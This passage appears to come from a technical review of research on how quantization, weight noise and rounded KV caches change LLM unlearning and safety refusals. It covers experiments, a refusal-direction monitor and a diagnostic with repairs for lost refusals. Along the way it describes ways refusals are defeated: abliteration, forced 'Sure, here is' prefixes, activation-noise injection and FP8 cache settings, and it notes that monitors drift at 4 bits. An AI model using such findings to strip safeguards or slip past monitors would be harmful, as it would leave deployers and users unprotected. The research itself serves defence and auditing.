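In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) describe it as established that quantization restores unlearned knowledge, but their own results for the standard methods mostly don't show this. After gradient ascent with a constraint, their model's score for reciting the novels was zero at both full precision and 4 bits. On the news articles, the same methods had barely worked even before quantization, so there was little for rounding to restore. They used a different base model for the novels, and small differences in training could also matter. A developer can't tell from the method's name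 alone whether the unlearning will survive quantization.

Most repairs make the weight changes larger. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold and updated only the parts of the model most involved in producing the forbidden text. For gradient ascent on the news articles, this lowered the 4-bit score on forgotten articles from 50.9 to 34.6, about the level of the retrained model, but it also lowered the score on retained articles from 45.8 to 32.5. In one model trained to forget the novels, accuracy on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1% to 0.2%.

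Abitante and colleagues froze the original weights W and trained two small matrices, B and A, whose product is added to them:

W′ = W + (α/r)·B·A

Here r is the inner dimension of the small matrices and α scales the change. Training so few numbers allows a higher learning rate with less damage to the model's other knowledge. For NPO on the novels, the 4-bit recitation score fell from 41.2 to 20.3, and the score on retained knowledge rose from 50.2 to 58.1. On the news articles, the 4-bit recitation score after gradient ascent was still 41.7, compared with 46.4 for the original model, so the model had hardly forgotten the articles.

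Wang and colleagues argue that unlearning leaves the weights in a narrow minimum of the loss, where a small change can bring the unlearned text back. During training, they temporarily round the weights to which forgetting is most sensitive, so that the model adapts to rounding, and they update only selected layers. On the same news test, their 4-bit model scored 33.0 on forgotten articles and 38.9 on retained ones, a better balance than the higher learning rate gave. The narrow minimum may explain why forgetting is fragile, but it less easily explains why rounding also restored the retained knowledge.

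*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a partial success with another method. Rounding to 4 bits raised the score on forgotten news articles by 9.4 points, but only to 28.8, and it lowered the score on the novels.

### Reading a model before it replies

Two models can give the same harmful answer for different reasons. One may not represent the request as dangerous at all, while the other does but answers anyway. The protocol in *Silent Alarm*, a July 2026 preprint, tries to separate these cases by examining a model's activations just before its first token:

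1. At each layer, multiply the activation vector by a matrix that estimates how a change there would affect the final layer. Turn the result into scores for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Take the 100 highest-scoring tokens and count those on a fixed list of words about danger, illegality and refusal.
3. Add the counts from all layers to get a total T for the prompt.
4. Compare 313 harmful prompts with 320 harmless ones that contain alarming words.

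The final score is the probability that a random harmful prompt has a higher total than a random harmless one:

score = P(T_harmful > T_harmless)

Random guessing would score 0.5. The researchers tested six models at 16 bits, INT8 and INT4 (NF4). A grader model separately scored the replies to the harmful prompts.

| Model | Danger score, 16-bit | Danger score, INT4 | Harmful replies, 16-bit | Harmful replies, INT4 |
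|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.975 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.973 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 0.969 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 0.854 | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 0.976 | 0.979 | 34.5% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, abliterated | 0.593 | 0.679 | 90.4% | 87.5% |

INT8 hardly changed the danger scores. At INT4, the smallest model's score fell below the 95% interval for its 16-bit score (0.872 to 0.922), but its harmful replies didn't increase. The paper treats such a drop as an early warning that a different attack might succeed. That is plausible, but confirming it would require running more attacks on the same builds.

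The INT4 versions of the three ordinary Qwen models also had relatively more compliance words among their top tokens on harmful prompts. The paper calls this the main vulnerability of quantized models, yet none of the three gave more harmful replies. Polite refusals contain some of the same words, so the signal is hard to interpret.

The abliterated model regained part of its danger score at INT4. The researchers suggest that rounding erased part of the precise edit that had removed the refusals. If so, rounding can undo an edit that made a model less safe, just as it can undo unlearning. The behavioural evidence is slight, since harmful replies fell by nine out of 313.

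The model with extra safety training had a high danger score but also a high rate of harmful replies. This suggests that the problem lies in what the model does after detecting the danger, which its text alone might not reveal. Some of those replies may have been misgraded, because the model was trained to offer a safe alternative and the grader favours plain refusals. The method also depends on its word list, and a correlation between those words and harmful prompts doesn't prove that the signals for those words cause refusal. The researchers say that a good score doesn't certify that a model is safe.

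### Dangerous capabilities and agents

Developers also test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, deceive its users or carry out a cyberattack as an agent. Rounding usually lowers average capability, but a build can still be more dangerous than its reference. In the unlearning results, some 4-bit builds knew more of the forbidden text than the full-precision models did. A reference can also score low on a dangerous task because it refuses, and a build that refuses less could score higher without gaining any skill.

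An average is also a poor measure of any one skill. When Zhang and colleagues rounded their original models to 4 bits, the one trained on the novels lost 15% of its score for reciting them and 38% of its score for answering questions about them. The one trained on news lost 41% of its reciting score and 15% of its question-answering score. If a hazardous skill makes up 1% of a benchmark, a 20-point gain in that skill raises the average by only 0.2 points.

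A weaker build may still be dangerous if a user can try repeatedly and recognise a success. Suppose rounding halves the chance of success from 20% to 10% per attempt. Over 20 independent attempts, the reference model has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, and the weaker build has an 88% chance. If the weaker build runs twice as fast, it can make 40 attempts in the same time, which raises its chance to 99%.

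A drop in accuracy too small to notice on short questions could remove much of an agent's ability to finish a long task, unless the agent can detect and correct its mistakes. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps without an error 61% of the time. At 98% per step, that falls to 36%.

The hazardous-knowledge tests in *KUDA* and *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* covered several precisions, but multiple-choice questions don't measure whether a model can plan and carry out an attack. They also don't measure deception, which depends on inclination as well as skill. Rounding could make a model more likely to tell a false story but worse at keeping it consistent.

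## Experiments that separate rounding error from random noise

The refusal audits did not show whether a 4-bit build behaves differently because of its particular rounding error or whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. If any disturbance would, the direction of the change is a property of the model, and all 4-bit builds of that model should change in the same direction. If the particular error matters, two builds of one model can change in opposite directions, in which case auditors who test different builds will disagree.

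Kaya tested this by giving 16-bit models an artificial error as large as the one from 4-bit rounding. The models were Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, the three chat models from the 8-bit comparison described earlier. Kaya wrote down the main tests before collecting the data for them, but in a private repository rather than a public registry.

### The tests and the 8-bit null

In the forced start, the model receives one of 562 harmful requests and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, then continues the reply. The eight tokens come from an abliterated copy of the same model. This measures how easily the model abandons refusal once the reply has begun to comply. In the free start, the model receives one of 400 jailbreak prompts based on tactics real users have tried, and writes the reply from the beginning.

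Each build and its reference answered the same prompts with greedy decoding, up to 128 tokens. A judge model labeled whether each reply at least partly complied with the request. The significance test uses only the prompts whose labels differ between the two, and checks whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other by more than chance would explain.

Kaya used the 8-bit builds as a null, a comparison where no real effect is expected. These builds assigned ordinary replies almost the same probability as the reference did, within 0.002 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log-probability). Yet they produced the 3% to 10% churn described earlier, with no measurable shift. At 4 bits, churn roughly doubled, to between 8% and 18.5%.

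Two sampled runs of the 16-bit Llama disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, almost as many as the 19.4% on which a 16-bit run and a 4-bit run disagreed. Because random sampling alone causes so many flips, a high flip count is not evidence that quantization had an effect, and Kaya based the conclusions on paired shifts in the rate.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

The table shows how each 4-bit build differed from its reference, in percentage points.

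| Measure | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Compliance with jailbreaks, free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |
| Refusal of harmless requests in jailbreak style | −1.0 | +5.7 | −8.6 |
| Refusal of plain harmless requests | −6.4 | −0.4 | +1.2 |

Two of these results passed a test that Kaya had planned in advance: the +6.2 for Qwen2.5-3B and the −10.3 for Llama-3.2-3B.

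Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, with replies to 68 prompts changing from harmless to harmful and replies to 33 changing the other way. Kaya also labeled 400 pairs of replies from the three models by hand, without seeing which build had produced each reply. These were all the pairs whose two replies the judge had labeled differently, plus a small random sample of the others. By Kaya's labels, Qwen2.5-3B shifted by 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33.

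The direction of that shift is well supported. Among the 101 Qwen2.5-3B pairs that the judge had split, Kaya found only the 4-bit reply harmful in 34 and only the reference reply harmful in 9. The size of the shift is much less certain, because the split pairs contribute only about 4.4 of the 19.4 points. The other 15 come from a handful of pairs in a random sample of 50 that represents 461 prompts. The judge's trouble with cut-off replies also matters, because 85% of the 4-bit replies hit the length limit.

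Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the jailbreaks at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. Among the prompts whose outcome changed, 54 switched from compliance to refusal and 13 from refusal to compliance. The 4-bit model also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2% compared with 9.5% at 16 bits. Its lower compliance therefore probably reflects a greater tendency to refuse that style rather than better recognition of harm. The comparison on harmless requests was exploratory, and its p-value of 0.017 is not corrected for multiple comparisons.

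Llama's drop in compliance also depended on how the reply began. When Kaya forced replies to the same jailbreak prompts to begin with "Sure, here is", the drop shrank to 1.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

General loss of ability does not explain either shift. The MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B lost more likelihood than the default 4-bit build, but its forced-start rate barely changed (−0.7 points). Llama lost the least likelihood of the three models at 4 bits but had the largest shift.

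The results for Qwen3-4B show why it is risky to rely on a small exploratory test. On 200 development prompts, the 4-bit build's jailbreak compliance rate was 10 percentage points higher than the reference's. On the 400 new prompts, the difference was 3.8 points and was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

### Artificial errors of the same size

For every weight matrix W, Kaya computed the rounding error E of the default 4-bit build and then made 16-bit models with altered errors:

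- The mirror, W − E, reverses the sign of every error.
- Three shuffled builds rearrange the errors at random within each group of 64 weights, so that a group keeps the same errors in a different order.
- Three Gaussian builds replace E with random noise, scaled so that each row of the matrix moves as far as it did under rounding.
- The scaled builds, W + aE, use half or twice the real error.

A further build, W + E in 16-bit format, reproduced both shifts, so the software that runs 4-bit files didn't cause them.

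| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| W + E in 16-bit format | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Mirror, W − E | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three draws | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six random builds average +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama, and neither average is distinguishable from zero. Neither model shifts consistently in one direction under disturbances of this size. Kaya concludes that the direction of each shift depends on the specific rounding error.

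This doesn't show that rounding does more harm than typical noise. Llama's six random builds have a standard deviation of 5.0 points, and the real build is only 1.8 standard deviations from their mean, so the rounding error could be an unlucky draw from the same distribution. For Qwen2.5-3B the real build is 2.8 standard deviations away, which is better evidence that rounding differs from noise, but this also rests on six draws. Kaya's interval for the gap between Llama's real and random builds, 5.9 to 12.3 points, accounts for the choice of prompts but not the variation between random draws.

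Llama's shuffled builds also averaged −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift, while its Gaussian builds averaged +2.5. Part of the effect may therefore come from the sizes of the errors within each group rather than their exact arrangement, but three draws of each kind are too few to tell.

### Why the shift grows in proportion to the error

Under the flip model, zero-mean noise shifts a refusal rate by ½ · ρ′(0) · σ², so E and −E produce the same shift, and doubling the error quadruples it. Kaya's results look different. The estimates for the mirror builds had the opposite sign to those for the real builds, although neither was distinguishable from zero by itself. Quadratic scaling of Llama's −10.3-point shift would give −2.6 points at half the error and −41 at twice the error. The measured shifts were −5.8 and −17.8, much closer to linear scaling.

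A likely reason is that a fixed weight error affects similar prompts similarly, so a given E moves the refusal margins of many jailbreaks the same way. If μ is the average change in the margin, positive toward refusal, then for small changes

shift toward compliance ≈ −ρ(0) · μ

where ρ(0) is again the share of prompts per logit at the border. Reversing E reverses μ, and doubling E doubles it. Over many random errors μ averages zero, so their shifts cancel out, but a single random error can have a μ well away from zero.

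A quality check can miss such a shift. The half-size error lowered Llama's log-likelihood by only 0.005 nats per token, which raises perplexity (a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text) by about 0.5%, yet compliance had already dropped by 5.8 points. In both models, halving the error made the drop in likelihood four to eight times smaller but only roughly halved the behavioural shift. As errors get smaller, a change in refusals can therefore remain measurable after the change in likelihood has become too small to notice.

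Other quantizers have errors that point in other directions, and their effects also differed. AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama's (+1.0). Q4_K_M shifted neither model measurably, though it still flipped 15.8% and 11.5% of the labels. MXFP4's error was almost unrelated to the default build's, with a cosine similarity of 0.07 for Llama, yet it lowered Llama's compliance even further, by 16.0 points. Nothing Kaya measured predicted which builds would shift.

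The study is limited in several ways. The models have 3 to 4 billion parameters, and the 4-bit builds come from two software packages. Kaya was the only human annotator and labeled only forced-start replies, so the free-start result relies on judge models. Each build gave one greedy reply per prompt, while deployed models usually sample. Most forced-start replies reached the 128-token limit, although both shifts were at least as large when the limit was tripled on a subset of 150 prompts.

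### The refusal direction

*Refusal in language models is mediated by a single direction* (Arditi and colleagues, 2024) traced refusals to one direction in a model's activations. Researchers estimate this direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. Removing it from the weights produces an abliterated model, which rarely refuses. If rounding error changes refusals by pushing activations along this direction, a deployer might detect the shift from the activations, without generating any replies.

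Kaya measured how far each build moved the activations along the direction, just before the reply or, in the forced start, just before the model's continuation. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B moved by −0.80, away from refusal, and its mirror by +0.13. The 4-bit Llama moved by +0.13, toward refusal, and its mirror by −0.13. All four signs match the shifts in behaviour.

The measure still predicts behaviour poorly. One Gaussian build moved Qwen2.5-3B's activations by −0.66 without making it measurably more compliant. The real 4-bit build moved them by −1.42 in the free start, where its compliance didn't rise. The Llama build with twice the error had the largest drop in compliance, even though its activations moved away from refusal. Across 14 or 15 builds per model, the correlation between movement and compliance was −0.44 for Qwen2.5-3B, which could be chance, and −0.54 for Llama, which was barely significant.

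Quantization can also change the direction itself. Chhabra and Khalili (2025) compared a model's refusal direction before and after quantization, and reported a cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means identical. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, points out that this figure means little without the number of prompts behind it, because two estimates from the same unchanged model also differ. With n prompts of each kind and activation vectors of length d, split the prompts into two halves and estimate the direction from each. The expected similarity of the two estimates is

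E[cos] ≈ 1/(1 + 4/κ), with κ = n·g²/d

where g is the distance between the harmful and harmless averages, divided by the typical spread of the activations in one dimension. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, with n = 89, d = 1,536 and g = 61.3, κ is about 218 and the expected similarity is 0.982.

Varshney then simulated quantization of that model. At 8 bits, the direction's similarity to the original was 0.9999, so it showed no sign of having moved. At 4 bits, the similarity was 0.9647. Split halves within the 4-bit model had an average similarity of 0.9803 (standard deviation 0.0052), so estimation error alone is unlikely to explain the drop. A safety monitor or steering method built on the 16-bit direction would be about 15 degrees off in the 4-bit model. Varshney has collected 45,000 replies to test whether such methods still work, but is withholding the rates until human labels have validated the keyword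 classifier that scored the replies.

### Matched noise on other tasks

Kaya's design extends earlier work on general ability. In *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2024) rounded the weights and activations of four models to 8 bits and compared the effect with that of artificial errors of the same total size. They measured how well the models predicted the last word of a passage. The artificial errors did about as much damage as rounding in the two BLOOM models and considerably more in the two LLaMA models.

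Accuracy depended on which values received the largest errors, and hardly at all on the shape of the random distribution. It fell least when large values received large errors, and nearly collapsed when small values received large errors. Two sets of errors with the same total size can therefore have very different effects, even if both are random.

*Bits or permutations?* (2026) compared 4-bit rounding with matched noise on multiple-choice questions. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 61.8% with rounding and 50.0% with noise. In a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it was 35.1% with rounding, 38.6% with one draw of noise and 33.4% with another. A single draw could therefore have made rounding look either worse or better than noise in the smaller model.

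Some quantizers multiply activations by a rotation matrix before rounding them, which spreads outliers over many dimensions and may make the rounding error behave more like random noise. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) found that with this step, 4-bit error resembled random noise and its size mattered more than its bias. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the error averages zero, roughly doubled the error's power and did more damage in every model. The resemblance to noise was incomplete, since matched noise reproduced only 59% of the damage in Llama-3.2-3B on a retrieval task.

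For refusals, Kaya knows of one earlier comparison, by Razan and Shivam (2026). They compared how random weight noise and real 4-bit error affect the margin at the first token of the reply. The noise model identified the vulnerable prompts, since the refusals that broke were those with the narrowest margins at full precision, but it predicted too few flips. In Shewale and colleagues' tests on reward models, however, the flip model predicted too many flips.

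### The safety basin

Random weight changes can also show how far a model is from losing its refusals altogether. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) changed the weights θ of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to θ + αd, where d is a random direction scaled in each layer to the size of that layer's weights, so α = 0.1 means a change of 10%. The study tested α from −0.5 to 0.5 and used keywords to count refusals of 80 plainly harmful requests.

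All four models kept refusing while α was small, but beyond a certain distance the refusals disappeared almost in a single step. Peng and colleagues call the flat region a "safety basin". General ability declined gradually, with no such plateau, as the weights moved away from their original values.

In Kaya's models, 4-bit rounding changed a typical matrix by about 9% of its size, well inside the range that Peng and colleagues explored. Peng's flat region is compatible with Kaya's shifts because the prompts differ. Models usually refuse direct requests like the 80 in Peng's test firmly, and small errors don't reverse firm refusals. Eighty prompts are also too few to rule out small changes. A model that refuses all of them could still have a true compliance rate close to 4%.

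Jailbreak success rates were much more sensitive to small weight changes, and some altered models resisted jailbreaks better than the original did. This is partly a selection effect, because attackers had tuned many of these prompts to work on the original weights, so changing the weights was more likely to break an attack than to improve it. Kaya's jailbreaks weren't tuned to the tested models, so selection doesn't explain Llama-3.2-3B's drop in compliance. The Llama-2 test also used only six jailbreaks, four of which worked on the original model.

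### Fresh noise in the activations

In all the weight experiments, the error stays the same from one token to the next. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added noise to the activations instead and drew it afresh each time the model ran:

A′ = A + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

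They did this at every layer, used harmful requests that models normally refuse, and repeated each test with 12 random seeds. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, labeled the replies. The table shows the highest average rate of unsafe replies for each model.

| Model | Unsafe without noise | Highest rate with noise | σ at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 5% | 31% | 0.20 |
| Gemma 7B | 6% | 26% | 0.08 |
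| Gemma-2 27B | 2% | 16% | 1.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 2% | 32% | 0.0075 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1% | 31% | 0.0095 |
| Qwen2 7B | 12% | 26% | 0.00325 |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 30% | 35% | 0.009 |

Unsafe replies can rise steeply with noise. Llama-3.1 gave 1.8% unsafe replies at σ = 0.0070, 13.5% at 0.0085 and 31.3% at 0.0095. The flip model predicts this kind of curve for a model that refuses few prompts by a narrow margin, since hardly anything flips until the noise is comparable to the margins. It also explains why every model moved toward compliance, since models usually refuse the prompts used. Shahani and Scheutz didn't test harmless requests, which might have shown a matching rise in over-refusal.

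The values of σ can't be compared between models, because some models have much larger activations than others. Gemma-2 27B tolerated more than 100 times as much noise as Llama-3 on this scale, but that is only weak evidence that it is more robust. Shahani and Scheutz also chose each range by looking for noise strong enough to change the results but weak enough to leave the text readable. The experiment therefore shows that refusals can fail before the text becomes incoherent, but not that they fail at the noise level of any particular quantizer or chip. Llama Guard 2 may also have labeled some garbled replies as unsafe, although the researchers checked replies by hand.

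Qwen2.5 7B was an exception. As the noise increased, it went straight from coherent refusals to incoherent or empty output. Shahani and Scheutz suggest that reinforcement learning with a reward for harmlessness made its refusals more resistant to noise. But Qwen2.5 was also trained on more than twice as much text as Qwen2, and the two possible causes can't be separated with only one model.

They also report that step-by-step reasoning survived noise largely intact, which was true of the structure of the solutions, but the answers were less often correct at higher noise. A reasoning model solved 4 of 15 competition problems without noise, an average of 3.8 at σ = 0.006, and 0.8 at σ = 0.008.

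### From random draws to single chips

Analog hardware can introduce both kinds of error. A chip stores each weight with a small error that stays roughly fixed at first, as in Kaya's random builds. The currents also fluctuate from one multiplication to the next, as in the activation experiments. These fluctuations mostly average out over many prompts, so repeated tests on one chip should give similar rates. In Shahani and Scheutz's tests, the 12 runs of Llama-3.1 at σ = 0.0085 each gave 12% to 18% unsafe replies.

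Fixed errors don't average out on a single chip. The shifts in Kaya's six random versions of Llama averaged close to zero, but three versions shifted by 6 to 7 points, two toward refusal and one toward compliance. The 95% intervals for all three exclude zero. A developer who simulated many chips and reported only the average refusal rate would hide such differences. If the shifts of individual chips averaged zero with a standard deviation of 4 points, about one chip in ten would comply with harmful requests at least 5 points more often than the reference.

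None of these experiments ran on an analog chip, so that spread is only an illustration. The errors Kaya tested were as large as those of 4-bit rounding, and an analog chip's could be smaller or larger. They were also independent or shuffled at random, while neighbouring devices on a chip can share errors, and a chip's errors change with time and temperature. Qwen2.5-3B varied much less than Llama, and none of its six random builds showed a shift distinguishable from zero.

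Every copy of a quantized file has the same rounding error, so a refusal test on one copy covers that error in all of them. Random noise causes different shifts in each analog chip, and testing one chip leaves the shifts in the others unknown.

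## Reduced precision in production serving

A company can serve the exact weights an evaluator tested and still change what the model computes. Its servers may round the KV cache, run some calculations at a different precision, or use a faster but less exact method of picking the next token. Changes in batch size and kernel also alter replies, as described earlier, but a badly rounded cache can degrade them far more.

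### Refusals with a rounded cache

In their June 2026 preprint, Xu and colleagues tested eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They left the weights at 16 bits and rounded only the keys and values in the cache. In most runs, the software rounded each key and value and converted it back to 16 bits before using it. The 1,894 prompts came from AdvBench (520), HarmBench (320 harmful requests), XSTest (450, both safe and unsafe), an instruction-following test (541) and the researchers' own set (63). The WildGuard classifier labeled each reply as refusal or compliance and agreed with human labels on 94% of 200 replies.

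Their main measure is the share of the reference's refusals that turn into compliance:

refusals lost = b / (refusals by the reference)

As before, b is the number of flips toward compliance. The measure excludes c, the number of flips toward refusal. The table gives AdvBench results as percentages and perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Cache | Refusals lost | Refusal rate, 16-bit and rounded | Perplexity, 16-bit and rounded |
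|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4-bit | 15.2 | 63.1, 61.9 | 5.22, 5.37 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 4-bit | 5.4 | 91.9, 88.5 | 5.30, 5.45 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4-bit | 90.3 | 99.0, 10.0 | 6.52, 44,985 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 4-bit | 0.2 | 98.8, 99.0 | 3.71, 4.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3-bit | 1.7 | 93.1, 96.3 | 6.43, 30.96 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3-bit | 0.8 | 99.0, 98.3 | 7.73, 11.72 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2-bit | 91.8 | 99.0, 8.1 | 7.73, 2,589 |

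No model lost more than 3.2% of its AdvBench refusals at 8 bits, but every model lost about half or more at 2 bits. Between those levels, the precision at which refusals broke down depended on the model, and Xu and colleagues conclude that no precision below 16 bits is safe for all of them.

Mistral-7B is the paper's main example of a silent failure, because it lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. But its overall refusal rate hardly moved. The percentages imply that 50 of its 328 refusals became compliance and 44 other replies became refusals. So 18% of its replies switched, but the refusal rate fell by only 1.2 points, which could easily be chance. Mistral-7B refused fewer AdvBench requests than any other model in the study, so it was probably close to the border between refusing and complying on many prompts. The 50 lost refusals still matter to anyone who relied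 on them.

Yi-1.5-9B is a better example of a silent loss. Its perplexity also rose by 3%, but 26 prompts flipped to compliance and only 8 flipped back. If both directions were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur about three times in 1,000. (Another table in the preprint gives a rounded refusal rate of 86.9% for this build, which would make the loss larger.)

The failures of Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B were much larger, but basic quality tests would have caught them. A perplexity of 45,000 means that the model predicts text about as well as random guessing among 45,000 tokens. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B passed 16.6% of the instruction-following tests, down from 69.5%, and WildGuard classified 97.2% of its replies to XSTest's safe prompts as refusals. Many of these replies were probably too garbled to be meaningfully labeled as refusal or compliance. In a human check that counted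 gibberish as refusal, 90.5% of its refusals still became compliance, so some of the harmful replies must have been readable, though the check covered only 200 replies from four models.

Llama-3.1-8B still refused harmful prompts at 3 bits, even though its perplexity rose almost fivefold. But it also refused more of the safe XSTest prompts (30.4%, up from 7.6%), so its apparent resistance came partly from a greater tendency to refuse prompts of any kind.

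Xu and colleagues put 512 to 8,192 tokens of encyclopedia text before the harmful request. Neither of the two models they tested became steadily worse as the text got longer, even though the cache held many more rounded vectors.

### FP8 caches in vLLM

Xu and colleagues also ran Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM on an ordinary NVIDIA card with 100 AdvBench prompts. With a 16-bit cache, the model refused 99 of them. Switching the cache to the FP8 layout with three fraction bits turned 7 of those 99 refusals into compliance (7.1%, 95% interval 3.5% to 13.9%). The layout with two fraction bits turned 30 into compliance (30.3%, 95% interval 22.1% to 40.0%). Hardly any prompts changed from compliance to refusal, so the overall refusal rate fell in this test.

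An operator can turn on either format with a standard setting, and 8 bits seems cautious compared with 4. Of the eleven models, this one was the most sensitive to cache rounding, so the figures are weak evidence of how often FP8 caches harm other models.

Speed statistics may not reveal the problem either. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them. When Qwen-2.5-7B was the larger model and had a simulated 3-bit cache, it refused none of the harmful requests. It accepted 43.4% of the drafted tokens, compared with 38.8% at 16 bits, and produced 24.2 tokens per second instead of 25.3.

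### How outliers erase small channels

Each position in a key or value vector is called a channel. A few channels have much larger values than the rest. If all channels share one scale, these large values make the quantization steps coarser for the others, as outlying weights do.

Suppose one channel runs from −50 to 50, another runs from −1 to 1, and both share one scale. Four bits give 16 levels, or 15 steps, so each step is 100/15, about 6.7. One level is at zero, and every value between −3.3 and 3.3 rounds to it, so the second channel becomes zero everywhere and its information is lost. With its own scale, the second channel would have steps of 2/15, about 0.13, and rounding would change no value by more than 0.07. At 8 bits, the shared step is 0.39, and the second channel keeps about half a dozen distinct values.

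Squared rounding error grows with the square of the range, so separate scales remove this fraction of the error in the channels that matter for refusals:

reduction = 1 − (average of R_c²) / R²

where R_c is the range of one such channel and R is the largest range in the layer. For a channel with range 2 beside an outlier with range 100, the reduction is 99.96%. For a channel with range 90 it is only 19%, because the shared scale already suits that channel almost as well as its own would.

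FP8 has a different weakness, which is that the gaps between its values grow with the size of the number, so it represents large channels more coarsely than small ones. Near 100, its values are 8 apart with three fraction bits and 16 apart with two, while 8-bit integers spread over a range of 100 are 0.39 apart throughout. If Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals depend partly on its large channels, this could explain why FP8 did so much more harm than a simulated 8-bit integer cache, which flipped only 0.2% of the model's refusals.

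Perplexity can miss this damage because it averages over everything the model uses to predict text, while refusal depends on a few directions in the activations. If those directions carry 1% of the average signal per dimension, the same noise is 100 times larger relative to their signal. Xu and colleagues describe safety features as 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable than the representation as a whole, but their derivation assumes signals of 0.1% to 1% of the average because these values would explain the gap they observed between perplexity and refusals. Their more direct evidence is that cache error along the refusal direction was 8.2 times larger in a model where separate scales helped little than in one where they helped a lot.

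### Diagnosis and repair

To find out where a model is vulnerable, Xu and colleagues use a four-step test that takes about 35 minutes of GPU time:

1. Round the cache of one layer at a time, keep the others at 16 bits, and count lost refusals on at least 50 prompts. The layer with the most is the critical layer.
2. Count the layers that lose more than 10% or 20% of refusals by themselves.
3. At the critical layer, compare one scale for the whole layer with a separate scale for each channel, usually on 20 prompts.
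4. Choose a repair from the results.

The third step gives the per-channel reduction, or PCR:

PCR = 1 − F_separate / F_shared

where F is the share of refusals lost. If a layer loses 40% with a shared scale and 10% with separate scales, PCR is 75%.

The researchers distinguish three ways refusals can fail. When PCR is above 70%, the refusal information lies mostly in small channels that lose precision because of the outliers, and finer scales should restore it. When PCR is below 30%, the information lies in the outlier channels, so the critical layers need to stay at 16 bits. In other models, many layers each do a little damage, so repairing one isn't enough. None of the eleven models had a PCR below 50%, so the pure outlier case is still a prediction. Qwen-2.5-7B, at 54.5%, is a mixture.

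The table shows the share of refusals lost on AdvBench before and after repair. "Groups" means one scale for every 64 channels.

| Model | Cache | Repair | Before | After | Extra cache memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4-bit | First 2 layers at 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2-bit | Groups | 91.8% | 2.7% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3-bit | Groups | 51.6% | 7.6% | 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3-bit | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% | 47% |
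| Yi-1.5-9B | 3-bit | Groups | 19.9% | 5.4% | 3% |
| Mistral-7B | 4-bit | Groups | 15.2% | 7.3% | 3% |

Recovery, the fraction of lost refusals that the repair prevents, ranged from 52% for Mistral-7B to 98% for Qwen-2.5-7B across the eight models with losses worth repairing. The choice of repair mattered a great deal for Qwen-2.5-7B, since repairing with groups left 88.2% of its refusals lost.

Xu and colleagues say the diagnostic identified the right kind of repair for all nine of their main models, but the rules leave some room for judgment. They prescribe groups plus some 16-bit layers for a model with a high PCR and many vulnerable layers, yet Mistral-7B fits that description and received only groups. A test on OLMo-2-7B, from a model family they hadn't used to develop the method, is more convincing. The diagnostic indicated groups, which cut lost refusals from 58% to zero on 200 new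 harmful requests.

A deployer can also switch to a better cache quantizer. KIVI gives each channel of the keys its own scale, which matters because rounding the keys caused most of the damage in eight of the nine main models. At 4 bits, KIVI reduced Qwen-2.5-7B's lost refusals from 90.3% to 13.8%. Rotating the vectors to spread out the outliers reduced Gemma-2-9B's lost refusals from 91.7% to zero at 2 bits, but raised Qwen-2.5-7B's from 80.2% to 92.4%. A label such as "4-bit cache" is therefore a poor guide to refusals unless it also includes the model and the quantizer.

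### Anthropic's faults of August 2025

Developers also have trouble keeping their own servers equivalent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why some of Claude's replies got worse in August and early September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and aims for the same quality on all three.

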